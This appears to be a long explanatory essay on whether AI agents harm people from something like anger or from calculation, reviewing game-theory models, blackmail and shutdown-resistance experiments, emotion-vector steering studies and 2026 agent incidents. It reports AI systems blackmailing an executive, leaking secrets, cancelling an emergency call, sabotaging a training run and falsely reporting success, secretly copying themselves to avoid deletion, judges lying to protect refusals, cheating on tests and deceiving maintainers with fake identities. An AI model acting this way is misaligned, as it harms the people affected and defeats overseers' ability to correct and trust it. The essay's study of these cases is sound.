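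The table below shows a simplified version of their game. Each side chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. The AI's result comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **AI attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking a peaceful opponent earns 4 because the winner takes the loser's resources. Mutual attack earns each side only 1 because fighting destroys much of what they are fighting over.

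If people keep the peace, the AI gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by attacking. If people attack, it gets 0 by keeping the peace and 1 by attacking. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

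Trusting people would not make peace the better choice for the AI. If it thinks people will keep the peace with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* points from peace and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, from attacking. Attacking is better by one point for any value of *p*.

Now suppose mutual peace becomes worth 5 to each side. If people keep the peace, the AI gets 5 by doing the same and only 4 by attacking, so mutual peace is now an equilibrium too. Mutual attack remains one, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If *p* is the probability that people keep the peace, the AI can expect 5*p* from peace and 1 + 3*p* from attacking, so it should keep the peace if it thinks *p* is above 50%. If mutual peace were worth 13, a probability above 10% would be enough.

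In the stag hunt, a habit of seeing hostile intent could start a war between parties that both prefer peace. An AI that mistakes routine maintenance for the first step of an attack will underestimate *p*, the probability that the other side will keep the peace, and may calculate that it should attack first. It would have wrongly seen hostile intent, as the boy who was hit by the ball did, but it would be acting without anger.

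### Raising the value of peace

Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable through trade. They would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes.

A right not to be deleted would be much less reliable. In the first table, people get 4 and a peaceful AI gets 0 when only people attack. To make the AI submit rather than fight back, people would have to give up more than 1 of their 4. That would leave them with less than 3, so they would do better by leaving the AI alone, and the AI would then do better by attacking them. A contract not to fight would not work either, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts that would enforce it.

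In their own version of the game, attacking a peaceful opponent earns 5,000, mutual attack earns each side 1,000, and each completed trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000 from peace. But expecting that many trades makes peace the better choice only for a side that is almost certain the other will keep it. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to keep the peace or attack would need to expect more than 2,000 trades.

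The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had earned through trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier profits, so only future trade would give it a reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein note that the cooperative outcome depends on the game having no fixed end. An agent that expects to be switched off at a known time has no trade after that point to lose, unless it cares what happens then.

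They cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The trial is better evidence for their argument, because owning shares gives people a stake in peace without necessarily introducing them to anyone on the other side. In the Indian cities, trade may have worked partly by making people like each other, which might not happen with an AI.

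Salib and Goldstein invented the payoffs and acknowledge that the results depend on them. They also treat humanity as one player, although a company might want to shut down an AI that its customers wanted to keep. The benefits of trade would disappear if AI systems no longer needed anything from people. So the argument shows only that conflict can arise without hatred.

### Signs that separate the routes

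Observers would often have to judge an AI's motive from its behavior. The table lists five signs, applied to the email agent that learns it will be replaced.

| Sign | Suggests retaliation | Suggests calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to its own aim | Exposes the affair, though this ends its leverage | Keeps the secret as long as the threat might work |
| Proportion | Also ruins the manager's credit and insults his family | Does only what might stop the replacement |
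| After the obstacle has gone | Keeps harming the manager once the replacement is off | Stops |
| Choice of target | Goes after whoever insulted it | Goes after whoever can cancel the replacement |
| Harmless alternative | Turns down a safe way to keep running | Takes it |

Each sign can mislead. A calculating agent might expose the affair to make its next threat more believable. Proportion is especially unreliable in a large conflict, because an opponent who survives may regroup and strike back. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to aim for permanent victory, so a purely strategic attack could look like hatred.

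The third sign depends on the kind of reaction. *Neurobiology of Aggressive Behavior* describes reactive aggression as aimed only at removing whatever provoked it. An agent acting from something like fear might therefore stop once the danger had passed, just as a calculating one would. Continuing would suggest revenge, or a belief that the manager was about to try again.

Researchers can learn more from whom an agent targets if the person who insults it is not the person who decides its future. For example, a colleague with no say in the agent's future could mock it, while a polite director signs the order to replace it. An agent that threatened the director would be trying to survive, whereas one that exposed the colleague's secrets would have nothing obvious to gain.

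The harmless alternative is probably the best of the five tests, because it lets a calculating agent get what it wants without doing harm. But the agent has to believe the offer. If the company only promised to move it to another server, a suspicious agent might reasonably keep its leverage. The researchers could complete the move first and then see whether the agent still sent the letters. They would still have to rule out role-play.

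### Remedies for each route

If an agent's aggression is reactive, developers could try to change how it interprets events. They could train it on ambiguous messages that turn out to be harmless, or on examples of people and AIs who stay composed when insulted. Operators who plan to replace the agent could also tell it politely and explain why. None of this would stop an agent that harms people because it has worked out that doing so serves its goals, and training in composure might only make its blackmail more polite.

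To prevent instrumental aggression, developers need to change the agent's goals or what it can gain by harming people. They could train it to care about the people affected, so that hurting them counts as a loss. Operators could keep private letters out of its reach, require a human to approve drastic actions, or give it an honest way to object to a decision. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose are another measure of this kind, meant for much more powerful systems.

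Punishment could fail against both kinds of aggression. Salib and Goldstein point out that it cannot deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because the AI has nothing left to lose. An agent that retaliates when provoked might treat the threat of punishment as another provocation.

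## Do models facing replacement act from something like anger, or from calculation?

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known test of an email agent facing replacement. Sixteen models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, played "Alex", an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional firm. In the inbox, Alex discovers that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair.

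The researchers also varied whether Kyle planned to replace Alex with a new system that afternoon. In some versions, they gave Alex a goal, usually to serve American interests, while the firm was turning towards a more global outlook. Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for cases where a model chooses by itself to harm the organisation it works for, to reach a goal or avoid replacement.

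The table shows how often ten of the models did harm in 100 runs of each version. The first two columns cover blackmailing Kyle, and the last covers leaking confidential military blueprints to a rival company that claimed to share Alex's goal.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
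| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, once in 100 runs.

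### Harm in pursuit of a goal

The leaks are the clearest evidence that the models were simply pursuing a goal. The emails told Alex that nobody would shut it down or restrict it and that leaking would not increase its influence at the firm, so it was not protecting itself. GPT-4.1, acting as Alex, still leaked the blueprints in 99% of runs. It also blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when he threatened both its goal and its existence, but never when it had no goal to defend.

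Frustration could also explain the leaks, though an agent that only wanted to hurt the firm could have sent the blueprints to anyone, and the rival that received them had offered to carry the goal forward. Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked the blueprints under each of the eight goals the researchers tried, including pairs of direct opposites. The rate ranged from 2%, when its goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84%, when its goal was individual autonomy.

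Goal pursuit explains Claude Opus 4's blackmail less well, because the model blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs even when it had no assigned goal and the emails said that its replacement would have the same priorities. In this version, models sometimes reasoned that they had served the firm well, so shutting them down must be bad for the firm. Some doubted that the new system really had the same priorities, or distrusted Kyle because of his affair. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the firm's interests and suspicion of the setup.

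The models' written reasoning usually read like planning. GPT-4.5 described using Kyle's secret as "the best strategic move", and Grok 3 Beta called it risky and unethical before choosing it. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed the pros and cons of five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking Kyle for a discussion, then chose to make a threat.

A few models exposed the affair without making any demand, but still with a practical aim. Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and wrote to Kyle's wife to cause a crisis at home that might distract him from the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff because the scandal might make Kyle lose his job. Exposure is therefore weaker evidence of spite than it seems, at least while the agent still has time to prevent the shutdown.

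In the most extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen. Alex could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, although its instructions forbade this unless the alarm was false. When Alex faced both replacement and a goal conflict, DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the call in 94% of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. GPT-4.5 cancelled it in 7%, reasoning that leaving Kyle there was the most rational way to protect American interests. Anthropic calls this scenario extremely contrived, and the plot resembles *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some models may have been imitating the film.

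### An inbox with only one way out

One criticism of the experiment is that it left Alex almost nothing else to try. The emails implied that colleagues had failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the board in time, and that any successor to Kyle would agree with him. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave more often.

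Anthropic acknowledges that it forced the models to choose between failure and harm, so that misbehaviour would take one form that was easy to count and compare. It also concedes that putting the affair so close to the deadline may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must go off. But it argues that a more realistic scenario might produce more blackmail, because Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more when the model said the situation was real.

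The criticism is right that 96% shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often an agent would blackmail its employer. The result is still informative, because when the researchers removed both the replacement and the goal conflict, the evidence of the affair was still in the inbox and no model used it. But a model playing a character in a thriller could also resort to blackmail only when the plot supplied a motive, so the comparison doesn't rule out role-play.

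The lack of harmless options is a bigger problem for identifying the motive, because the experiment couldn't show whether Alex would have taken one. Anthropic does say that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them, which counts against the idea that Alex wanted to hurt Kyle.

### When Claude thought the scene was real

In another 500 runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment.

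| Claude Opus 4's conclusion | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Test | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No conclusion | 13.8% | not stated |

The model blackmailed less when it thought nobody in the scenario was real, whereas it should have blackmailed more if it was treating the scenario as a harmless game. It could still have been role-playing in a more absorbed way, continuing a thriller without considering whether it was one.

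The figures also don't prove that believing the scene was real caused the blackmail. The researchers could not assign the belief at random, and a model already inclined to blackmail Kyle may also have been inclined to believe the story. Even when Claude Opus 4 said the scene was real, its blackmail rate was far below the 86% or 96% it reached when it wasn't asked to consider the question. Having to consider whether it was being tested may have made it more cautious, whatever it concluded.

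*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The rate remained low, but the increase is good evidence that the model had sometimes refrained from blackmail because it recognised the test.

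### How researchers found emotion vectors

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. So in April 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, looked for patterns of internal activity that might reveal more.

The team chose 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each one. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity and identified the pattern characteristic of each emotion, called an emotion vector. Researchers can test whether a vector affects behaviour by adding it to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model works, which is called steering.

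The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. The researchers changed only the dose. As the dose became more dangerous, the "afraid" vector grew stronger and the "calm" vector weaker.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions? (2026)* questions how far these patterns resemble human emotions. It argues that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, whereas Claude's vectors are uniform. The vectors also change what the model writes without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as an emotion would in an animal. This is a reasonable objection to calling the vectors emotions, but it does not undermine the finding that changing them changes what the model does.

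The vectors also differ from human feelings in how long they last. They mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If the model writes a story about a jealous husband, they track the husband's emotions, and may return to tracking Claude's own reactions when the story ends. A person can hold a grudge for years, but an agent whose anger ends when the subject changes would probably need something else to continue a feud, such as a saved note about who had wronged it.

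### Desperation

The team tested an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across scenarios like Alex's. The "desperate" vector first became active while the model was reading Kyle's desperate emails begging a colleague to keep quiet. It then became active during the model's own response, spiking as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail Kyle. The activity returned to normal when the model went back to ordinary emails.

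The model blackmailed more often when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector and less often when they strengthened the "calm" vector. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, the model's writing sometimes became frantic, and in one run it wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports a similar result in Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from Google. Gemma blackmailed an executive about two-thirds of the time on the same prompt, and steering it along a direction from calm to desperate raised or lowered that rate. The usual steering methods did not work well on a direction that tracked the model's decision itself. The effect of desperation is therefore not unique to Claude, though this evidence comes from only two models.

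Desperation differs from hostility because a desperate person may hurt someone without wishing them harm. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure and spiked when Claude considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening this vector made such cheating more common, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common. Claude had nobody to resent in these tasks, so the "desperate" vector can push a model to break rules without any ill will.

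In some of these runs, Claude wrote composed, methodical reasoning while the added desperation was causing it to cheat. Subtracting calm increased cheating by about as much, but also produced outbursts and gleeful celebration. So the businesslike tone of the 2025 blackmail does not prove that the motive was unemotional.

### Anger

Anger had a less regular effect. Moderately strengthening the "anger" vector increased blackmail, but at high strength the model exposed Kyle's affair to the entire company, which destroyed its own leverage.

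This result fits hostility better than any other with Alex, because the model hurt Kyle even though doing so reduced its own chance of survival. It also fits Aristotle's description of anger as an impulse to take conspicuous revenge, since the model emailed the whole staff. The moderate dose shows that anger can also make an agent more willing to use a strategic threat, so successful blackmail does not rule out anger.

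The experiment shows more about how anger can affect a model than about whether replacement makes a model angry. The researchers added the anger themselves through steering. In the runs without steering, they singled out desperation as the vector that rose when the model chose blackmail.

The model may also have exposed Kyle as part of a bad plan rather than out of anger, since Gemini 2.5 Flash exposed him in 2025 in the hope of removing him. Strong steering can damage a model's reasoning, and a model with damaged reasoning might waste its leverage without wanting revenge. To check this, researchers could strengthen an unrelated emotion, such as pride, by the same amount. If the model still told the whole company, damaged reasoning would be a better explanation than anger. They could also let the model steered toward anger learn that Kyle had cancelled the replacement, and see whether it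 still sent the email.

Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, as though the model had become less hesitant. Together with the effect of moderate anger, this fits Huesmann's idea that a script for retaliation depends on high anger or low fear. The match is suggestive, but a less nervous model might be more likely to take any risky action, including one meant to help someone.

Anthropic also found the "angry" vector active without steering in a conversation where nobody had threatened Claude. A user wanted help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who were spending heavily, and the vector stayed active throughout Claude's reasoning about the harm. This is only one example, but it suggests that harm to other people may anger a model more easily than its own replacement does.

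Training a model to sound calmer may not remove such reactions. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors come largely from pretraining, and that post-training changes when they become active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training strengthened gloomy and brooding patterns and weakened intense ones such as exasperation. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions could teach it to hide them, which would make an angry agent harder to notice.

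### Resisting shutdown

A model can resist being switched off without harming anyone. In 2025, Palisade Research, an American organisation, ordered several models to shut down. Most complied, but OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 sometimes resisted, according to TRT World, citing a report in *The Guardian*.

One possible explanation is that the instructions were unclear. A model with a job to finish may misinterpret whether people want it to put the job or an order to stop first. Palisade rewrote the instructions to remove the ambiguity and repeated the tests, and Grok 4 and o3 reportedly still resisted. This makes confusion a less likely explanation for those two models, although rewritten instructions can still be ambiguous, and a model can fail to follow even clear ones.

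Models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them they would never run again. This fits goal pursuit, since a permanent shutdown interferes with an agent's goals more than a pause does. The ominous warning may also have made the situation more like a story about a machine fighting for its life. Palisade says nobody has a robust explanation. None of this is evidence of hostility, because the models interfered with a shutdown mechanism and had no person to punish.

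### Models with a pain signal

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that AI models would hurt people to relieve their own distress. McRae (2026) used the title *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away*. The research behind these reports doesn't support that claim well, and the researchers have since changed their interpretation.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a representation of pain in 25 openly available models. They used sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation, moral injury and repeated failure, and compared them with sentences about fear, other bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral subjects. The basic calculation was

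pain direction = average activity on pain sentences − average activity on comparison sentences.

The subtraction removed much of what pain shares with other unpleasant states. The researchers then removed some of the remaining variation that was prominent in the comparison sentences.

Researchers fine-tuned three Qwen 2.5 models to stop denying that they could feel pain, then had them choose between two buttons. In the first version of the study, one button would supposedly relieve the pain but harm the user, for example by deleting photos of their children. NDTV's *AI Chose To 'Hurt' Humans When Faced With 'Pain'. What Researchers Found* reports that the two larger models chose the harmful button in 0% to 4% of their first decisions without the pain signal, and in 25% to 71% with it. When the button failed to remove the signal, the models pressed it again in 88% to 97% of trials, compared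 with 24% to 72% when it worked.

A working button removed the signal that had been distorting the model's choices, so the model would have pressed it less often afterwards whether or not it had wanted relief. The drop in presses therefore doesn't establish that the model was seeking relief, though the behavior looks like that of an animal seeking a painkiller.

The study's revised version, from the end of October, tested this by offering no relief. With steering, the models still chose to delete the user's photos, another model's weights or their own weights in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% without steering. When the middle-sized model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues now think the signal mainly disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm, and that the choices reflect this more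 than an attempt to escape.

Spite towards the user could explain why the models chose a harmful button when a harmless one was available, but not why they deleted themselves. The middle-sized model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it was not simply confused. Steering may instead have made the models play a different character. In a separate test, models with a strong pain signal called themselves worthless, failures and bad people, and a character like that might choose the harmful button because it seems fitting. The buttons were also imaginary, so no photos were actually lost.

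The models' own reports do little to settle the question. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers asked the smallest of the three models about its state after each choice while the pain signal was on. The model did not mention pain in any of 1,212 trials, including 373 in which it had just chosen the harmful option. In *What the 'AI Torture Chamber' Debate Got Wrong About the Research*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that the original paper does not claim that models consciously feel pain.

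The study has limited bearing on the email agent. When Tagliabue and colleagues measured how models reacted to different conversations, threats of shutdown scored 0.70 standard deviations above average for fear but only 0.23 above average for pain. Users who denied the model's version of events or repeatedly rejected its work activated the pain direction much more strongly than those threats did. A fear signal as strong as the pain signal produced far fewer harmful choices. News of a replacement is therefore unlikely to put a model in the state that made the study's models destructive.

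### Models in 2026

Newer Claude models have mostly stopped blackmailing Kyle since Anthropic changed its training. Lynch and colleagues cite the progress reported in later system cards, the safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models. Other kinds of agentic misalignment remain, and most of the examples Lynch and colleagues found have little to do with survival.

They searched for failures in simulated workplaces, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent for a team that was removing a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected that this would leave the model unable to say that it withdrew its consent. After Gemini raised the objection twice, the project leader restricted where it could post and told it the decision was final.

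Gemini then replaced a data file with zeros, so the training ran for three hours without removing anything, and reported that everything had gone well. It had reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would restart it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered in 13 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 11, GPT-5.5 in seven and Grok 4.3 in three. These four models told the team what they had done in every case except one Kimi run.

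A person silenced by their boss might well have been angry. Gemini had access to the team's messages and could have used them against the project leader, but it interfered with the training run instead, as an agent would if it cared about the outcome. In another run, after the leader caught it tampering, it decided to confess as a tactic, because a big investigation would delay the project.

Another experiment measured this kind of calculation more precisely. Lynch and colleagues had models read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 plainly refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to judge whether it had complied. The researchers varied only what they told the models would happen to their answers. The table shows how often the models wrongly answered that Claude had complied.

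| Judge | An honest answer would train refusals away | A false answer would train refusals away |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 3.3% |

The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so in many cases the judges were apparently lying to protect behaviour they approved of. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong answer in 11.1% of cases in the first condition, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1.1%. This doesn't show that those models are more honest in general, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important.

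Self-preservation has not disappeared either. In another simulation, Gemini was instructed to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, Gemini wrote, "I can't risk being deleted", and copied its memory files to a public website. It removed the copy when the operator told it to, but secretly made another. It harmed nobody, and the transcript fits a wish to keep running much better than a wish to retaliate.

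Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models, so their rates do not show which model is safest. In 12 of the 20 sabotage runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

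## How do AI systems respond to insult, refusal and obstruction?

Most of the opposition an AI agent meets is much milder than replacement. A user swears at it, a reviewer rejects its work, or it can't complete its task. These events may still affect a model strongly, since repeated rejection of its work activated Tagliabue and colleagues' pain signal more than threats of shutdown did. Because milder opposition leaves the agent running, self-preservation is a less likely explanation if the agent harms someone in response.

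### Returning rudeness

People often answer rudeness with rudeness. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) tested whether ChatGPT does the same, using five real arguments over parking spaces from YouTube videos. At each turn, they gave ChatGPT the argument so far and asked for "the most plausible response" by the next speaker.

Researchers scored the rudeness of each turn by people and ChatGPT, adding two points for every stock insult or threat, one for every rude word and one for addressing the other person as "you", then adjusting for length. "Idiot" counts as both a stock insult and a rude word, so it scores 3 before the adjustment, and adding "you" and a swear word makes it 5. People's turns scored about half a point more than ChatGPT's on average. ChatGPT swore less and relied more on sarcasm and other implied insults, which appeared in 27% of its turns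 and 9% of people's. But its score rose by about 0.08 points a turn, and it eventually produced crude insults and a threat to scratch someone's car.

*AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, Lancaster University's press release about the study, said that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". The experiment doesn't support that, because ChatGPT was predicting what one stranger would say to another in a dispute, not responding to insults aimed at it. People tend to get ruder as such disputes go on, so accurate predictions would get ruder too.

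Tantucci and Culpeper argue that a long hostile conversation can override the training that normally keeps ChatGPT polite. ChatGPT wrote things that its training discourages, but it was writing insults for a character, which is different from insulting a user. At some points it asked the researchers to confirm that the material was for an academic project. They also conclude that ChatGPT matched the rudeness of the previous turn, as people do. The estimated gap was 0.10 points, with a credible range from −0.44 to 0.65, which is compatible with either a close match or a sizeable gap.

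In one dispute, ChatGPT was ruder than the real person. A woman had joined the argument by saying "Excuse me" and asking a man to move, but ChatGPT had her begin with "Jesus, get a grip". ChatGPT may portray public quarrels as harsher than they really are. Current models might not do this, since OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

Other researchers have been rude to the model itself. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT became less engaged when prompts were impolite but did not become clearly impolite in return. Penn State researchers wrote 50 multiple-choice questions, each in five versions from very polite to very rude, and gave each version to GPT-4o ten times, according to United Nations University's *The Politeness Paradox*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost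 its accuracy* that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of the very rude versions correctly, four percentage points more than for the very polite ones.

Four points is only two questions out of 50, and some older models had done worse when users were rude. Still, GPT-4o apparently didn't retaliate by giving wrong answers. That was the only way it could have retaliated, because the prompts told it to reply with a single letter.

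### Punishing a partner in repeated games

A repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a model a better opportunity to retaliate. Each round could use the payoffs from the game of peace and attack, with players choosing to cooperate or defect instead. Each player would then earn 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player would earn 4 and the other would earn nothing.

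*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) describes GPT-4 as "rather unforgiving" in repeated games. The model mostly defected, especially after its partner had defected once.

GPT-4 may have done this to score well rather than out of a grudge. If its partner defects once and then cooperates for the rest of the game, GPT-4 gets 3 points a round by cooperating again and 4 by continuing to defect. The same paper acknowledges that defecting can be the best choice when a player knows how many rounds there will be and that the other player will always cooperate.

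Refusing to forgive can also protect a player, because a partner who knows about it has a strong reason to cooperate. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes a tournament between language models and classical strategies. Some games had a 5% chance of ending after each round, so they lasted 20 rounds on average. With the payoffs above, two players who always cooperate can expect 60 points each in such a game. If one player always defects and the other cooperates only until the first defection, the defector can expect 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 23 in total.

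In this tournament the models won more often, and by wider margins, as the number of rounds grew. A player can finish ahead of its opponent only by defecting while the opponent cooperates more often than the opponent does the same to it. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the models that finished ahead were greedy or kept punishing opponents who had started to cooperate again.

Other models have been more cooperative. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large cooperated more as the rounds went on. GPT-4o's choices also depended on the language of the game, and in some pairings it cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. A stable tendency to hold grudges should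 not depend on the language. All these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would treat a partner who had let it down.

A better test of spite would let a model give up some of its own points to reduce its partner's in a round announced as the last, when punishment can no longer improve the partner's behaviour. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a public goods game fairly similar to this test, and every model in it rewarded more than it punished.

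### Two agents with rejected code

In 2026, two AI agents offered code to projects run by volunteers, and people turned both down. The agents reacted very differently.

In February, the first agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), describes the proposal as a response to a request for a potential minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name.

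The post accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes its complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The post was apparently right that he had not rejected the code for being bad, but it described a rule about one task as discrimination by Shambaugh against AI agents.

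Several signs suggest that the agent was retaliating. Its code offered only a small improvement, its attack was personal, and it could have looked for another task. Insulting a volunteer is also a poor way to persuade him to accept a contribution. But people sometimes shame officials in public to make them reverse a decision, so the agent may have been applying pressure. Its choice of target fits both explanations, because the man who had refused the code also had the power to accept it.

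It's also unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Willison thought it was fairly autonomous, since it had responded to the rejection with a post it had written. 404 Media was more sceptical and pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where people had clearly posed as AIs. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the operator's account, the agent was a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

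An anonymous account is hard to check. If the operator had told the agent to stand up for itself in public, the post would be evidence of obedience more than anger. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so it is hard to attribute the post to any one model's character. Even if the agent acted alone, it may have been reproducing a familiar kind of angry post about unfair maintainers. The case is a plausible example of reactive aggression, but only weak evidence of hostile feeling.

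The second agent was taking a test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts at a cybersecurity challenge in July. In the most serious case, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

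A student named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent changed the code to look harmless, claimed the suspicious part was left over from private testing and kept insisting that the maintainer accept the change. It then used a second false identity to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, but he checked the code again, and the maintainer rejected the change.

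This agent did more dangerous things than the one that attacked Shambaugh, but it looks less angry. Its deception was instrumental, a way to get past people. It undermined Demir's warning because the warning was keeping it from getting the maintainer's approval. AISI thinks it acted to complete its task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tried to hurt Demir after its code had failed.

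AISI had made this behaviour easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and not telling the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, the wrong prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and agents also broke the limits in some runs with the correct instructions.

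AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The five other models had none in 44 runs combined. The nine Mythos 5 cases were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. AISI is unsure when the agents realised that their actions affected real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise might have seen the deception as a legitimate move in a game.

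### Agents with an impossible task

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also faced an obstacle, but an accidental one. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of cybersecurity skills, and some of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 joined the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI systems to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

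| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about or reach the program that scored them | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the system they had to work on | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

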